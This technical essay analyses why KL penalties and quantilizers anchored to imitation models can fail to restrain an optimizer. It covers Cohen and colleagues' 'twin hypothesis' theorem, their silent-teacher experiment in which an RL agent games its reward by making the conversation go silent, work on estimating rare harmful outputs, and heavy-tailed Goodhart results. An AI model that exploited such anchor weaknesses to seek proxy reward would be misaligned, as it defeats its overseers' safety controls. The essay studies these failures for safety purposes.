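E_π[c] ≤ (E_τ[c] + Σ [β(a) − τ(a)]⁺ c(a)) / q.

If no outcome costs more than C, and δ is the total probability that β wrongly adds, this becomes

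E_π[c] ≤ (E_τ[c] + δC) / q.

A quantilizer can multiply harm by 1/q even when that harm exists only in the learned model β and not in people's true behavior τ. The quantilizer can therefore be harmful even if τ is perfectly harmless.

Suppose again that β puts 0.0005 of its probability on behavior that no human shows, and that the proxy reward ranks this behavior above everything else. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 samples from the top thousandth of β, so it chooses this behavior half the time. The table gives the result for other values of q, and for a β that puts only 0.000001 of its probability on such behavior.

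| q | Chance of inhuman behavior, δ = 0.0005 | Chance of inhuman behavior, δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.0005 | 100% | 0.2% |

A quantilizer held to τ itself would never show the behavior at any q.

The example assumes the worst case, in which the proxy ranks β's mistakes above the cutoff. If the mistakes were mostly gibberish and the proxy scored gibberish low, they would fall below the cutoff and the quantilizer would discard them. If they were spread evenly through the ranking, the quantilizer would make them only as often as β does, once in 2,000 tries. Serious trouble requires β to overestimate an action's probability and the proxy to also overestimate its value. These errors are more likely to coincide than it might seem, because developers fit both models to fairly ordinary human behavior, and both have to extrapolate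 everywhere else.

Errors about things that people do occasionally raise the training loss even less. If people take some harmful shortcut once in a thousand times and β assigns it a probability of two in a thousand, that probability is too high by 0.001, but the error raises the training loss by only 0.0003 nats.

A KL limit is more fragile than a quantilizer. With δ = 0.0005, a policy can show the inhuman behavior half the time at 3.1 nats from β, and every time at 7.6 nats. Improving β helps very little, because the worst case depends only logarithmically on δ. To keep the behavior below 1 percent under a limit of 10 nats, its probability under β would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁷. A quantilizer with the same limit would need δ below about one in two million. That is demanding, but developers could check it by sampling.

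### How much data it takes to rule out an action

Some of this error comes from the data and not from the learner. Suppose that someone watches people make the same kind of choice n times and never sees a certain action. If its true frequency were p, the chance of missing it every time would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p with 95 percent confidence, this chance has to fall to 5 percent, which requires

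n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Ruling out a one-in-a-million action therefore takes about three million observations. A company might have that many customer-support conversations, but there haven't been three million decisions about how to handle a bank run or whether to shut down a power station.

A learner that accounts for its own uncertainty should therefore leave some probability on actions it has never seen. Laplace's rule of succession gives an unseen action a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n observations. After 2,000 observations this is about 0.0005, the figure in the example. A learner can thus reason well and still assign too much probability to an action. Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general version of this result for an ideal Bayesian learner.

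Real models can do better than Laplace's rule because they generalize. A model trained on text about millions of employees can learn that employees seldom commit fraud, without three million examples of each temptation. But the low probability it assigns to fraud then depends on the assumption that new situations resemble the old ones, which data from the old ones can't confirm.

### How errors accumulate over long sequences

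A language model chooses one token at a time, and an agent takes one action at a time, so small errors add up. Suppose that at every step β assigns probability 0.0005 to tokens or actions no person would choose there.

| Steps | Chance that β departs from human behavior at least once | Total training cost, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 20,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

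The loss per step is the same in every row. Over 2,000 steps, the model wrongly assigns a total probability of 0.63 to sequences that contain a departure, so even a very mild quantilizer with q = 0.5 could choose only from those sequences.

Most single departures would be trivial, such as an odd word, so what β predicts afterward matters a lot. Training provides no direct information about this. For a model that predicts one step at a time, KL(τ‖β) is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories that people produce. A history that people never produce has zero weight, so after a departure β could predict anything without raising its expected loss.

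The 5-gram model, an old kind of language model, is a severe example. It counts how often each word follows the previous four. Most combinations never occur in the data, so developers smooth the counts, which gives unseen words a small probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains that once the sampler picks such a word, the new history is also missing from the data, so the model has only smoothed guesses for the next word. The text turns into nonsense, although the same model without smoothing writes locally coherent text. Neural networks generalize far better, and one odd word seldom ruins the rest of their text, but their training objective has the same gap.

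The number of inhuman steps depends heavily on whether the model recovers from its errors. Over 100 steps with an error rate of 0.0005 per step, a model that returns to human behavior immediately after each error takes 0.05 inhuman steps on average. A model that never returns takes about 2.5, fifty times as many. As long as errors remain rare, this second average grows roughly with the square of the total number of steps.

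An optimizer can also exploit a β that tends to continue inhuman behavior once it has started. Suppose β starts an inhuman pattern with probability 0.0005 but then continues it with probability 0.99 at each step. A policy that always starts the pattern and never stops adds 7.6 nats of KL divergence from β at the start and only 0.01 nats per step after that, for a total of 8.6 nats after a hundred further steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model under a fixed KL limit, they also observed high KL divergence at the start and low divergence afterwards.

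### When the reference gives too little probability

A reference model can also make the opposite error and give too little probability to reasonable actions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this error can ruin training, even though it makes the anchor tighter.

They studied simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint. The usual reference model is a neural network that outputs a normal distribution over actions in each situation, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. If the optimized policy is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence in one dimension is

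KL(π‖β) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

The σ₀² in the denominator causes the trouble. Take a policy with σ = 0.1 whose mean is 0.5 away from the reference's mean.

| Standard deviation of the reference, σ₀ | KL(π‖β), in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.01 | 1,297 |

A reference model should be uncertain far from the demonstrations, so σ₀ should be large there. Rudner and colleagues found that σ₀ collapsed toward zero instead. Training rewards the network for fitting the demonstrations but not for being uncertain elsewhere. They also proved that the gradient used to update the policy grows in proportion to 1/σ₀², without bound as σ₀ approaches zero.

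To check that this was the cause, they used a reference whose mean achieved 60 percent of optimal performance and changed only the variance. With smaller variances, the penalty and the gradients exploded and the robots learned less or nothing. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, they gave several references the same mean, which by itself succeeded about 80 percent of the time. With variances estimated by neural networks, the trained policy never succeeded more than about 20 percent of the time, much less often than the behavior it was supposed to stay close to. With a variance that grows with distance from the demonstrations, it succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time.

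Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. It keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward μ₀ where μ₀ is only a guess. An overconfident reference is therefore unsafe, because it can hold the policy firmly to an action that no person chose.

A reference that spreads its probability widely in unfamiliar situations helps a robot explore and learn, but it also gives more probability to actions nobody has demonstrated, which can be a problem for safety. Whether a network gives such actions too much or too little probability depends on its design. A normal distribution can narrow almost to a point, leaving almost no probability for other actions, while a language model's output layer always gives every token some probability.

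### Measured errors on rare and ordinary text

A language model's errors on rare text are hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They trained a network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the text it generated as the language to learn, so they could compute every sentence's true probability. They then trained other networks on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 new ones.

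The networks gave real sentences too little probability, especially rarer ones. More data reduced the error at first, but it leveled off well above zero in tests with up to 30 million sentences. To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues damaged sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, up to 30 times each. The networks gave heavily damaged sentences too much probability. They therefore erred in the direction that matters most for an anchor, by underestimating rare sentences that the source does produce and overestimating sequences that it almost never would.

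The networks were small by today's standards, and damaged sentences are mostly gibberish, which a reward model would probably score low. The experiment doesn't show that the networks also overrated coherent but inhuman plans. But the task was easier than modeling people, because the networks had nearly the same design as the source they imitated.

Developers dealt with the unreliable tail of these distributions through truncation sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step and samples from the rest. This protects text sampled directly from β, but it doesn't protect an anchored policy if developers compute the penalty from the full distribution, which still includes the tail.

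More recent comparisons use real people's answers to cloze tests, in which participants read the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 3,085 sentence openings, each completed by at least 100 people. The best model gave a probability of only about one in four to words that three in four people chose. Larger models matched people better, but all the models spread their probability too evenly. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) had found that most models underestimated the probability of people's answers by several orders of magnitude.

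If these models give human answers too little probability, they must give other words too much. But those other words may still be ones people would use. The models learned from written text, and people may choose differently when finishing a sentence in an experiment than when writing one. The samples are also small. If a word never appears in 100 answers, up to 3 percent of people could still choose it, by the same calculation that gave three million observations for a one-in-a-million action.

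### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

If people never show a behavior, all the probability that β assigns to it is error. Developers can therefore measure δ directly by estimating that probability, without knowing τ in detail. They can draw as many samples from β as their compute allows, but direct sampling becomes impractical for very rare outputs.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested alternatives on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top prediction on random token sequences. The true probabilities, established with about four billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026)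 used the same test and added its own method, multilevel splitting.

| Method | How it works | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Counts how often the output occurs | Almost always zero for these outputs |
| Importance sampling | Searches for inputs that trigger the output, then corrects for having searched | Often zero for the rarest outputs, because the search finds no trigger |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent | Too high, especially for the rarest outputs |
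| Multilevel splitting | Approaches the output through a series of easier thresholds | Less bias, but more scatter and some severe underestimates |

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best, but they first adjusted each method's results using the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They did this partly because their score was undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without this adjustment and found that quadratic logit decomposition was the strongest of the earlier methods. Multilevel splitting usually beat it when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but not when underestimates counted much more. For choosing q, penalizing underestimates more heavily seems right, because an overestimate of δ leads developers to optimize less than they safely could, while an underestimate can lead them to optimize so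 much that a rare error becomes common.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens after random inputs are very different from plans. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied something closer to real use. For each of many queries, they measured the probability that a Claude model would give a harmful response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then used the ten highest probabilities in a small test set to predict the highest probability in a set up to about a thousand times larger. Their method applies a transformation suggested by the statistics of extreme values, then fits a straight line to the tail.

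The method that used only the tail predicted a probability for the worst query that was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries, predicted too low a probability 72 percent of the time. In predicting how common dangerous queries are, the log-normal method was wrong by a factor of several thousand on average, and the tail method by a factor of less than ten. Even very good knowledge of a model's typical behavior is evidently a poor basis for conclusions about its extremes. Jones and colleagues also found that harm could become likely over many queries even when no single query was likely to produce it.

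Work in 2026 has moved from single tokens to whole responses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) generated 4.2 million stories from a small model trained on children's stories, and looked for unusually difficult prose as an example of unwanted output. Direct sampling was enough to study typical stories, but the tails required specialized methods. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) altered models internally to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered versions, and corrected for the change. Its estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling, and its advantage over direct sampling was greater for rarer outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead concentrates sampling on promising partial answers, and describes the field as still at an early stage.

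None of these estimates compares a model with people, so somebody still has to decide which outputs a person would never produce. The estimates also describe β before any optimization. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. They note that searching for failures by optimization has a drawback, because it finds some too rare to matter in practice. Those rare failures can matter for an anchored optimizer, because it performs such a search as part of its normal operation. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling, which finds one-in-a-billion failures for safety tests, is itself a form of anchored optimization. It uses the same formula as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the score of the unwanted token in place of the reward.

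## Why a Bayesian imitator leaves room for simple, inhuman policies

The errors described so far come from limited data, imperfect networks and a training loss that hardly penalizes additions. Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal Bayesian learner would not avoid such errors. No matter how much safe human behavior it has seen, it still assigns a tiny probability to the hypothesis that people will start seeking reward once something new happens. That probability is enough to let an optimizer switch to seeking reward while adding only a fixed amount of KL divergence, however long the optimizer then behaves unlike any person.

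### Predicting people with a mixture of hypotheses

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the people it watches. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability to every possible action after every possible history, and each has a prior weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to one. After each observed action, the learner multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales. Its prediction is the weighted average

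β(a) = Σ w(ν | history) ν(a).

This learner does extremely well by the standard that training uses. If the trusted policy τ is on the list, then β gives every sequence of actions at least w(τ) times its probability under τ, so

KL(τ‖β) ≤ ln [1/w(τ)].

Under this bound, if τ starts with a weight of one in a million, the learner's total expected error is at most 13.8 nats, however many actions it predicts. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves a version that holds for every individual sequence and every hypothesis on the list. But the bound is on KL(τ‖β), and bounding that divergence does not constrain an optimizer.

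In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed that the list of hypotheses include every one that a computer program can express, with a prior weight of 2^−ℓ for a program of ℓ bits. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. This formalizes Occam's razor. The description length of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a short description, while a million coin flips almost always need about a million bits.

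### A twin for every hypothesis

Suppose the learner watches a company's support staff. One hypothesis is that they answer customers politely. Another is that they answer politely until the first message that arrives on a 29 February, and from then on do whatever earns the highest customer rating. If the records contain no 29 February, the two hypotheses assign the same probability to every record. The ratio of their posterior weights therefore stays equal to the ratio of their prior weights, however many such records the learner sees.

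Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues applies this idea to every hypothesis at once. Let E be an event that has never happened, and let U be the reward.

1. Take any program that predicts people, and write a longer one, its twin. Until E happens, the twin runs the original program. Afterwards it searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some target v, and predicts that policy's actions.
2. The extra code takes at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum of the description lengths of U, E and a number that fixes the target, plus a constant for the search itself.
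3. The twin's prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so this ratio survives all the data.
4. Every hypothesis has a twin, and the weights of all the originals add up to one. When E first happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. All the twins predict the same reward-seeking policy π. So β gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times its probability under π, and

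KL(π‖β) ≤ Δ ln 2.

If Δ is 30 bits, the twins hold about a billionth of the weight, and switching to π adds at most 21 nats of KL divergence. (The theorem as printed has the looser bound Δ/ln 2, which is 43 nats.) The bound doesn't depend on what the agent later observes, how long the future is, or how people really behave, so it holds even if no person would ever act as π does.

An optimizer can also imitate β exactly until E occurs, which leaves its whole KL budget for afterward.

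So any KL limit of Δ ln 2 or more allows an expected reward above v, and v can be close to the maximum. A KL penalty has the same weakness. With penalty weight λ, the optimal policy does at least as well as π on the penalized objective, so its expected reward is at least v − λΔ ln 2. If rewards are between 0 and 1, λ is 0.001 and Δ is 30 bits, its expected reward is at most about 0.02 below v.

The theorem is only about reward, and Cohen and colleagues assume separately that near-maximal reward is dangerous. If the highest reward for a task comes from doing the job well, the theorem gives no cause for worry.

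### Why the optimizer pays only once

A policy can behave unlike people for a million steps and still be only 21 nats from β, a model of people, because β keeps learning from the history, which includes the agent's own actions. Each time the agent does what the twins predict, the twins gain weight in β. After a while β assigns high probability to the inhuman behavior, so continuing it adds almost nothing to the divergence.

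For example, suppose the twins hold 2^−30 of the weight and predict the agent's actions with certainty, while the ordinary hypotheses give each of those actions a probability of 1/8.

| Actions since the event | Cost if there were no twins, in nats | Cost with the twins, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 20.8 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 208 | 20.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,079 | 20.8 |

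For the first few actions, the twins make no difference. By the tenth, they have as much weight as all the ordinary hypotheses combined, and from then on the policy incurs almost no further penalty. Similarly, a person who had watched the agent take a hundred strange actions would no longer be surprised by the next one.

The agent needs an optimizer to get through those first ten actions. Simply sampling from β would produce the switch about once in a billion such events. Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that plain imitation of people would very likely not cause human extinction, since no person has ever taken total control of humanity and a good imitator wouldn't either. They reject an argument, which they trace to Krueger, that a learner will prefer the simple explanation "people do this optimally" to the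 longer "people do this the way people do". They reply that the learner has to fit all its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome".

The twins are cumbersome in this way, and Δ measures how cumbersome they are. The two papers are therefore consistent. A weight of one in a billion is small enough to make sampling from β fairly safe, but an optimizer with a budget of 21 nats can raise that weight to 1.

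### More data hardly helps

A larger set of human demonstrations contains more kinds of events, so E, the simplest event that has never happened, has a longer description, which raises the penalty for switching. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the effect by comparing the simplest new event in a person's second month of life with the simplest one in the past month. How much this helps depends on how fast the penalty rises.

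A new event of the form "step number 2ⁿ has arrived" always occurs before the history doubles in length, and describing it only requires specifying n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits. After a million steps the next such event has n = 20, and after a trillion it has n = 40, which takes about one more bit to specify. This million-fold increase in data therefore raises the safe KL limit by only about 0.7 nats. Under Laplace's rule, by comparison, the same increase makes an unseen action in a familiar situation about a million times less likely. Data is very good at ruling out behavior in situations that recur, but nearly useless for ruling out a hypothesis about what people will do when something happens for the first time.

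Proposition 2 of the paper is stronger. As the history grows, the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including log log log t. The proof uses step numbers that are enormous but easy to describe, such as towers of powers. No real system will run long enough to reach most of these, so the extreme slowness matters little in practice. The powers of two are more troubling, because the wait for the next one is never longer than the history so far.

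Real agents meet simple new events all the time. To a language model, every date after its training data ends is new, and so is every product released since. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving car developers, who keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

One reader of Cohen and colleagues objected on LessWrong that novelty should affect the reward as much as the imitation. If a learner can work out what would earn reward in a new situation, it can probably work out what normal behavior would be there too. Another reader replied that reward often extends further, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if it took steps they would never have thought of. Both points seem right, but neither removes the problem. A good Bayesian imitator does extend normal behavior to new situations and gives it nearly all of the probability,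 but the optimizer uses the small probability left for other behavior.

### How large is the cost for a real model?

The 30-bit figure is only an illustration, and it probably errs in the optimizer's favor. Most of the uncertainty comes from two terms in Δ.

The number that fixes the target is the product of v and the probability the mixture gave to the entire history so far. The search needs this product because the exact probability of the history isn't computable. If that probability is around 2^−1,000,000, specifying the exponent takes about 20 bits, and fixing the target reward to within one part in a thousand takes about another ten. Unless the history has a pattern that makes the number shorter to describe, this term alone uses up the 30 bits.

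The bound also includes a constant for the search itself. Cohen and colleagues call it small, since it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. But a hundred characters of ordinary code, at eight bits each, come to 800 bits, or 555 nats. A chatbot whose answers stay within 10 nats of its reference model remains far below a bound of 555 nats. An agent that writes a million tokens at an average of 0.01 nats per token reaches 10,000 nats, which would be enough for the switch many times over.

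The theory cannot supply a better number, because program length depends on the programming language. Solomonoff's theory allows any universal language, and over long enough sequences the choice makes little difference on average. For a particular object, however, Sterkenburg notes that the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. If reward-seeking takes ten thousand bits to express in the chosen language, Theorem 1 is still true, but it is a concern only for budgets above about 7,000 nats.

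A more basic objection is that Solomonoff induction isn't computable, so nobody can run it. Cohen and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that appears there may also appear in real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

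Sterkenburg doubts that "approximate" means much here. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal language and computational limits. Solomonoff induction is attractive because it eventually learns any computable pattern, and every such approximation loses that property. One therefore has to study the biases of each particular learner directly.

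The literature on language models has not settled the matter. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training a language model computably approximates Solomonoff's prior, and proves that the approximate prior never exceeds the true one. The twin argument needs a lower bound instead, because the problem arises only if the learner gives the twins at least some share of its weight. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view.

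The twin argument needs much less than Solomonoff's full theory. It works for any Bayesian learner that can represent the hypothesis "people behave as before until something new happens, and then seek reward". If that hypothesis has posterior weight r when the new thing happens, switching to reward-seeking adds at most ln(1/r) to the KL divergence from the imitator. In practice, the size of this bound depends on how much probability a trained network assigns to such a change in behavior.

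There is reason to expect networks to favor some simple behaviors much more than others. Sterkenburg discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who drew a network's parameters at random and checked which logical function it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with the length of its compressed description. But the reward-seeking policy in Theorem 1 is simple in a different sense. Its program is short, but running it means searching through possible policies, which could take longer than the age of the universe. A network does a limited amount of computation per token, so it cannot implement that policy as written. It seems more likely to leave room for behavior that is easy to carry out, such as repeating a phrase or saying nothing. If such behavior happens to earn a high reward, an optimizer can still exploit it.

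### Quantilizers and bits of strategy

A quantilizer protects against the twins better than a KL limit does at the same divergence, but this protection disappears when q is small enough. Suppose again that the twins hold exactly 2^−30 of the weight. A KL limit of 10 nats allows the optimizer to switch to reward-seeking 51 percent of the time. A quantilizer over whole plans with the same divergence switches at most once in 49,000 times. It can switch every time only when q falls to 2^−30. Theorem 1 bounds the density ratio of every sequence of actions by 2^Δ, so in general a quantilizer offers no protection against the twins once 1/q reaches 2^Δ.

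There is also an informal argument that a q-quantilizer is roughly as powerful as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.001, that is about ten bits. The argument has two halves:

- Suppose the reference distribution consists of strategies from random programs. A strategy with an n-bit program then has a probability of about 2^−n. A quantilizer with a q that small chooses that strategy or something that scores at least as well.
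- Conversely, list samples from the reference distribution in a fixed pseudorandom order. About one sample in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so an optimizer needs only about log₂(1/q) bits to point to one.

A quantilizer's bits of optimization only select from what its reference distribution offers. With q = 0.25 and a reference of real human attempts at making coffee, the optimizer has two bits, enough to pick one of four human attempts. Even ten bits pick one of about a thousand things that people do. With a Solomonoff mixture as the reference, the same bits can go toward specifying a program, and Δ bits are enough to specify one that seeks reward. It therefore seems too pessimistic to conclude, as some people do, that quantilizers are no safer than an optimizer with a narrow output channel, which they already regard as inadequate. Their argument is best taken as a warning about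 reference distributions that contain every short program.

### Would another distance work better?

Cohen and colleagues also ask whether KL divergence is the wrong measure. They compare it with the total variation distance, the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one policy into the other, and find that total variation is much worse. They prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward, even if β is a perfect copy of τ.

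In the earlier example of plans for raising profits, a total variation limit of 0.1 would let the optimizer move ten percentage points of probability from doing nothing to committing fraud, even if people never committed fraud. A KL limit would rule out fraud completely only if its reference probability were exactly zero, and a Bayesian imitator almost never assigns a probability of zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise against aiming for ideal Bayesian imitation in a reference model, and propose a learner that withholds probability when it is unsure.

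### The silent teacher

To test whether something like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from Mistral that had no training as an assistant, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model for the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, between 0 and 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

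The reward is a plausible but poor proxy for good teaching. Happy students may well have good teachers, but the agent gets the *sum* of the scores, so it also gains by fitting more replies into the transcript. An empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5, so thirty empty replies would total 15, while five delighted ones would total at most 5.

The researchers first tried the usual method, a constant penalty per token, but could not find a weight that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. The profit example showed the same sensitivity to λ. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode and whose output set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They trained three agents with a budget of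 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then did the same, and they exchanged empty turns until the transcript was full. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, the limit was too tight for the change in spacing, and the teacher could not reliably keep the student silent. It still used nearly all of the 10 nats to move toward silence, with moderate success.

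The agents diverged from Mixtral mostly in the first few turns, as in the theory, because Mixtral assigns a higher probability to further empty turns once a transcript contains several.

Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows the share of comparisons that the less optimized teacher won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
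|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against the 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

More optimization made the teaching worse and simpler. GPT-3.5-turbo was not a strong judge even in 2024, but telling a teacher who talks from one who doesn't takes little skill.

### Total divergence and divergence per token

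The researchers also retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. This did not make the teacher seem more normal, because a longer episode leaves more time after the switch. The 10-nat agents gave empty responses about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often.

An average per token can be very misleading. Budgets of 10 nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 tokens both come to about 0.04 nats per token, but the agents with the larger total budget fell silent much more. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total.

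A comment on *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, a forum post about why language models seldom pursue bizarre solutions, suggests what this might look like in a more capable system. The commenter suspects that a KL penalty mostly acts on individual sentences, so it keeps the text fluent but still lets a model write well-formed paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should cheat. The penalty does apply to the whole text, so it also covers plans. But if the reference model would readily continue a bad plan once the text has introduced it, the optimizer is penalized only for introducing it.

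On LessWrong, a reader of Cohen and colleagues likened the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a classifier to make a large error. The reader proposed applying the penalty at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a summary of the conversation would have to look normal. A summary such as "the teacher ignored the student" would presumably be very unlikely for a real lesson. The reader acknowledged that someone would have to test whether a model actually assigns such summaries a low probability. Divergence from the true human policy would not need this addition, because it already covers the whole conversation.

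### How far the experiment supports the theory

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents are further from people than from Mixtral. Since e^10 is about 22,000, a policy that always does something people do less than once in 22,000 conversations is more than 10 nats from people. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." The 10-nat agents are at most 10 nats from Mixtral, so Mixtral must be overestimating how often teachers do this.

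The conclusion is probably right, but the argument is less rigorous than it looks. It works best for an agent that falls silent in nearly every conversation, but the 10-nat agents had only moderate success. If an agent fell silent in half its conversations, people would have to do so in fewer than about one in two billion conversations to put the agent more than 10 nats away. For the 20-nat agents, which were much more consistent, the threshold is one in 485 million. Nobody has data that could confirm that teachers fall silent so rarely.

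Mixtral also learned from text, not from watching teachers. That text may have included broken transcripts and blank worksheets, where empty turns are normal. If so, Mixtral could be predicting its training data accurately, and the mistake would be treating that data as a record of how teachers behave. The anchor would fail to keep the agent close to real teachers whether the error came from Mixtral's predictions or from the choice of data, but a better learner would fix only the prediction error.

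The experiment leaves one step of the theory untested. Theorem 1 relies on "do whatever maximizes reward" being a short description, which makes reward-seeking simple *because* it is optimal. Silence is simple whether or not it is optimal, and it earned a high reward only because of how this particular reward worked. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they consider the rest of the argument confirmed, namely that the reference model gave too much probability to a simple, inhuman behavior and the optimizer found and amplified it. That slightly overstates the result. The conversations contained no unprecedented event, so the experiment doesn't show that novelty makes the reference model more permissive.

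The harm was also mild, since a teacher who won't speak is rude and useless but not dangerous. The paper describes its result as bad rather than catastrophic. Mixtral was too weak for anything worse, and the agent's policy was a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral's internal activity. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, which Cohen and colleagues published in July 2025, still described current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

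No replication seems to have appeared since, although the models of late 2026 are far more capable, both as references and as optimizers. A more informative experiment would use a task in which the highest-scoring strategy takes real planning to find and isn't a repetitive pattern like silence. It would measure how far, in nats, that strategy diverges from the reference model in both familiar and new situations.

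## How heavy-tailed reward error defeats a KL penalty

A KL penalty could fail even if the reference model β matched the trusted policy τ exactly. A policy within 10 nats of β would then be within 10 nats of human behavior, but the reward might still be wrong. If the reward error X is heavy-tailed under β, the result can be catastrophic Goodhart, and the theorems of Kwa and colleagues show how.

### Large errors at almost no KL cost

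Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the original is less than ε. The proof constructs one:

1. Choose a large threshold t and a constant c. Multiply the probability of every error above t by the same factor, so that together these errors have probability c/t. Scale down everything else in proportion.
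2. Errors above t are larger than t on average, so they now contribute more than (c/t) × t = c to the mean. Before the change they contributed almost nothing, so the mean rises by about c or more.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln[1/P(X > t)], where P(X > t) is the original chance of an error above t.
4. If the error is heavy-tailed, then for any a > 0, however small, P(X > t) is larger than e^(−at) once t is large enough. The logarithm is then less than at, and the divergence less than ac. Since a can be as small as one likes, the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

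If the reward error follows a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1, its mean is 1.5 and errors above a threshold t average 1.5t. A policy that produces errors above t with probability 10/t therefore raises the mean error by about 15, however large t is.

| Threshold t | Chance of a larger error under β | Chance under π | Rise in mean error | KL(π‖β), in nats |
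|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

From the first row to the last, the density ratio for these errors grows from ten million to ten trillion, but its logarithm grows only from 16 to 30. Over the same rows, the errors become a thousand times less frequent under π, so the divergence falls by a factor of about 500.

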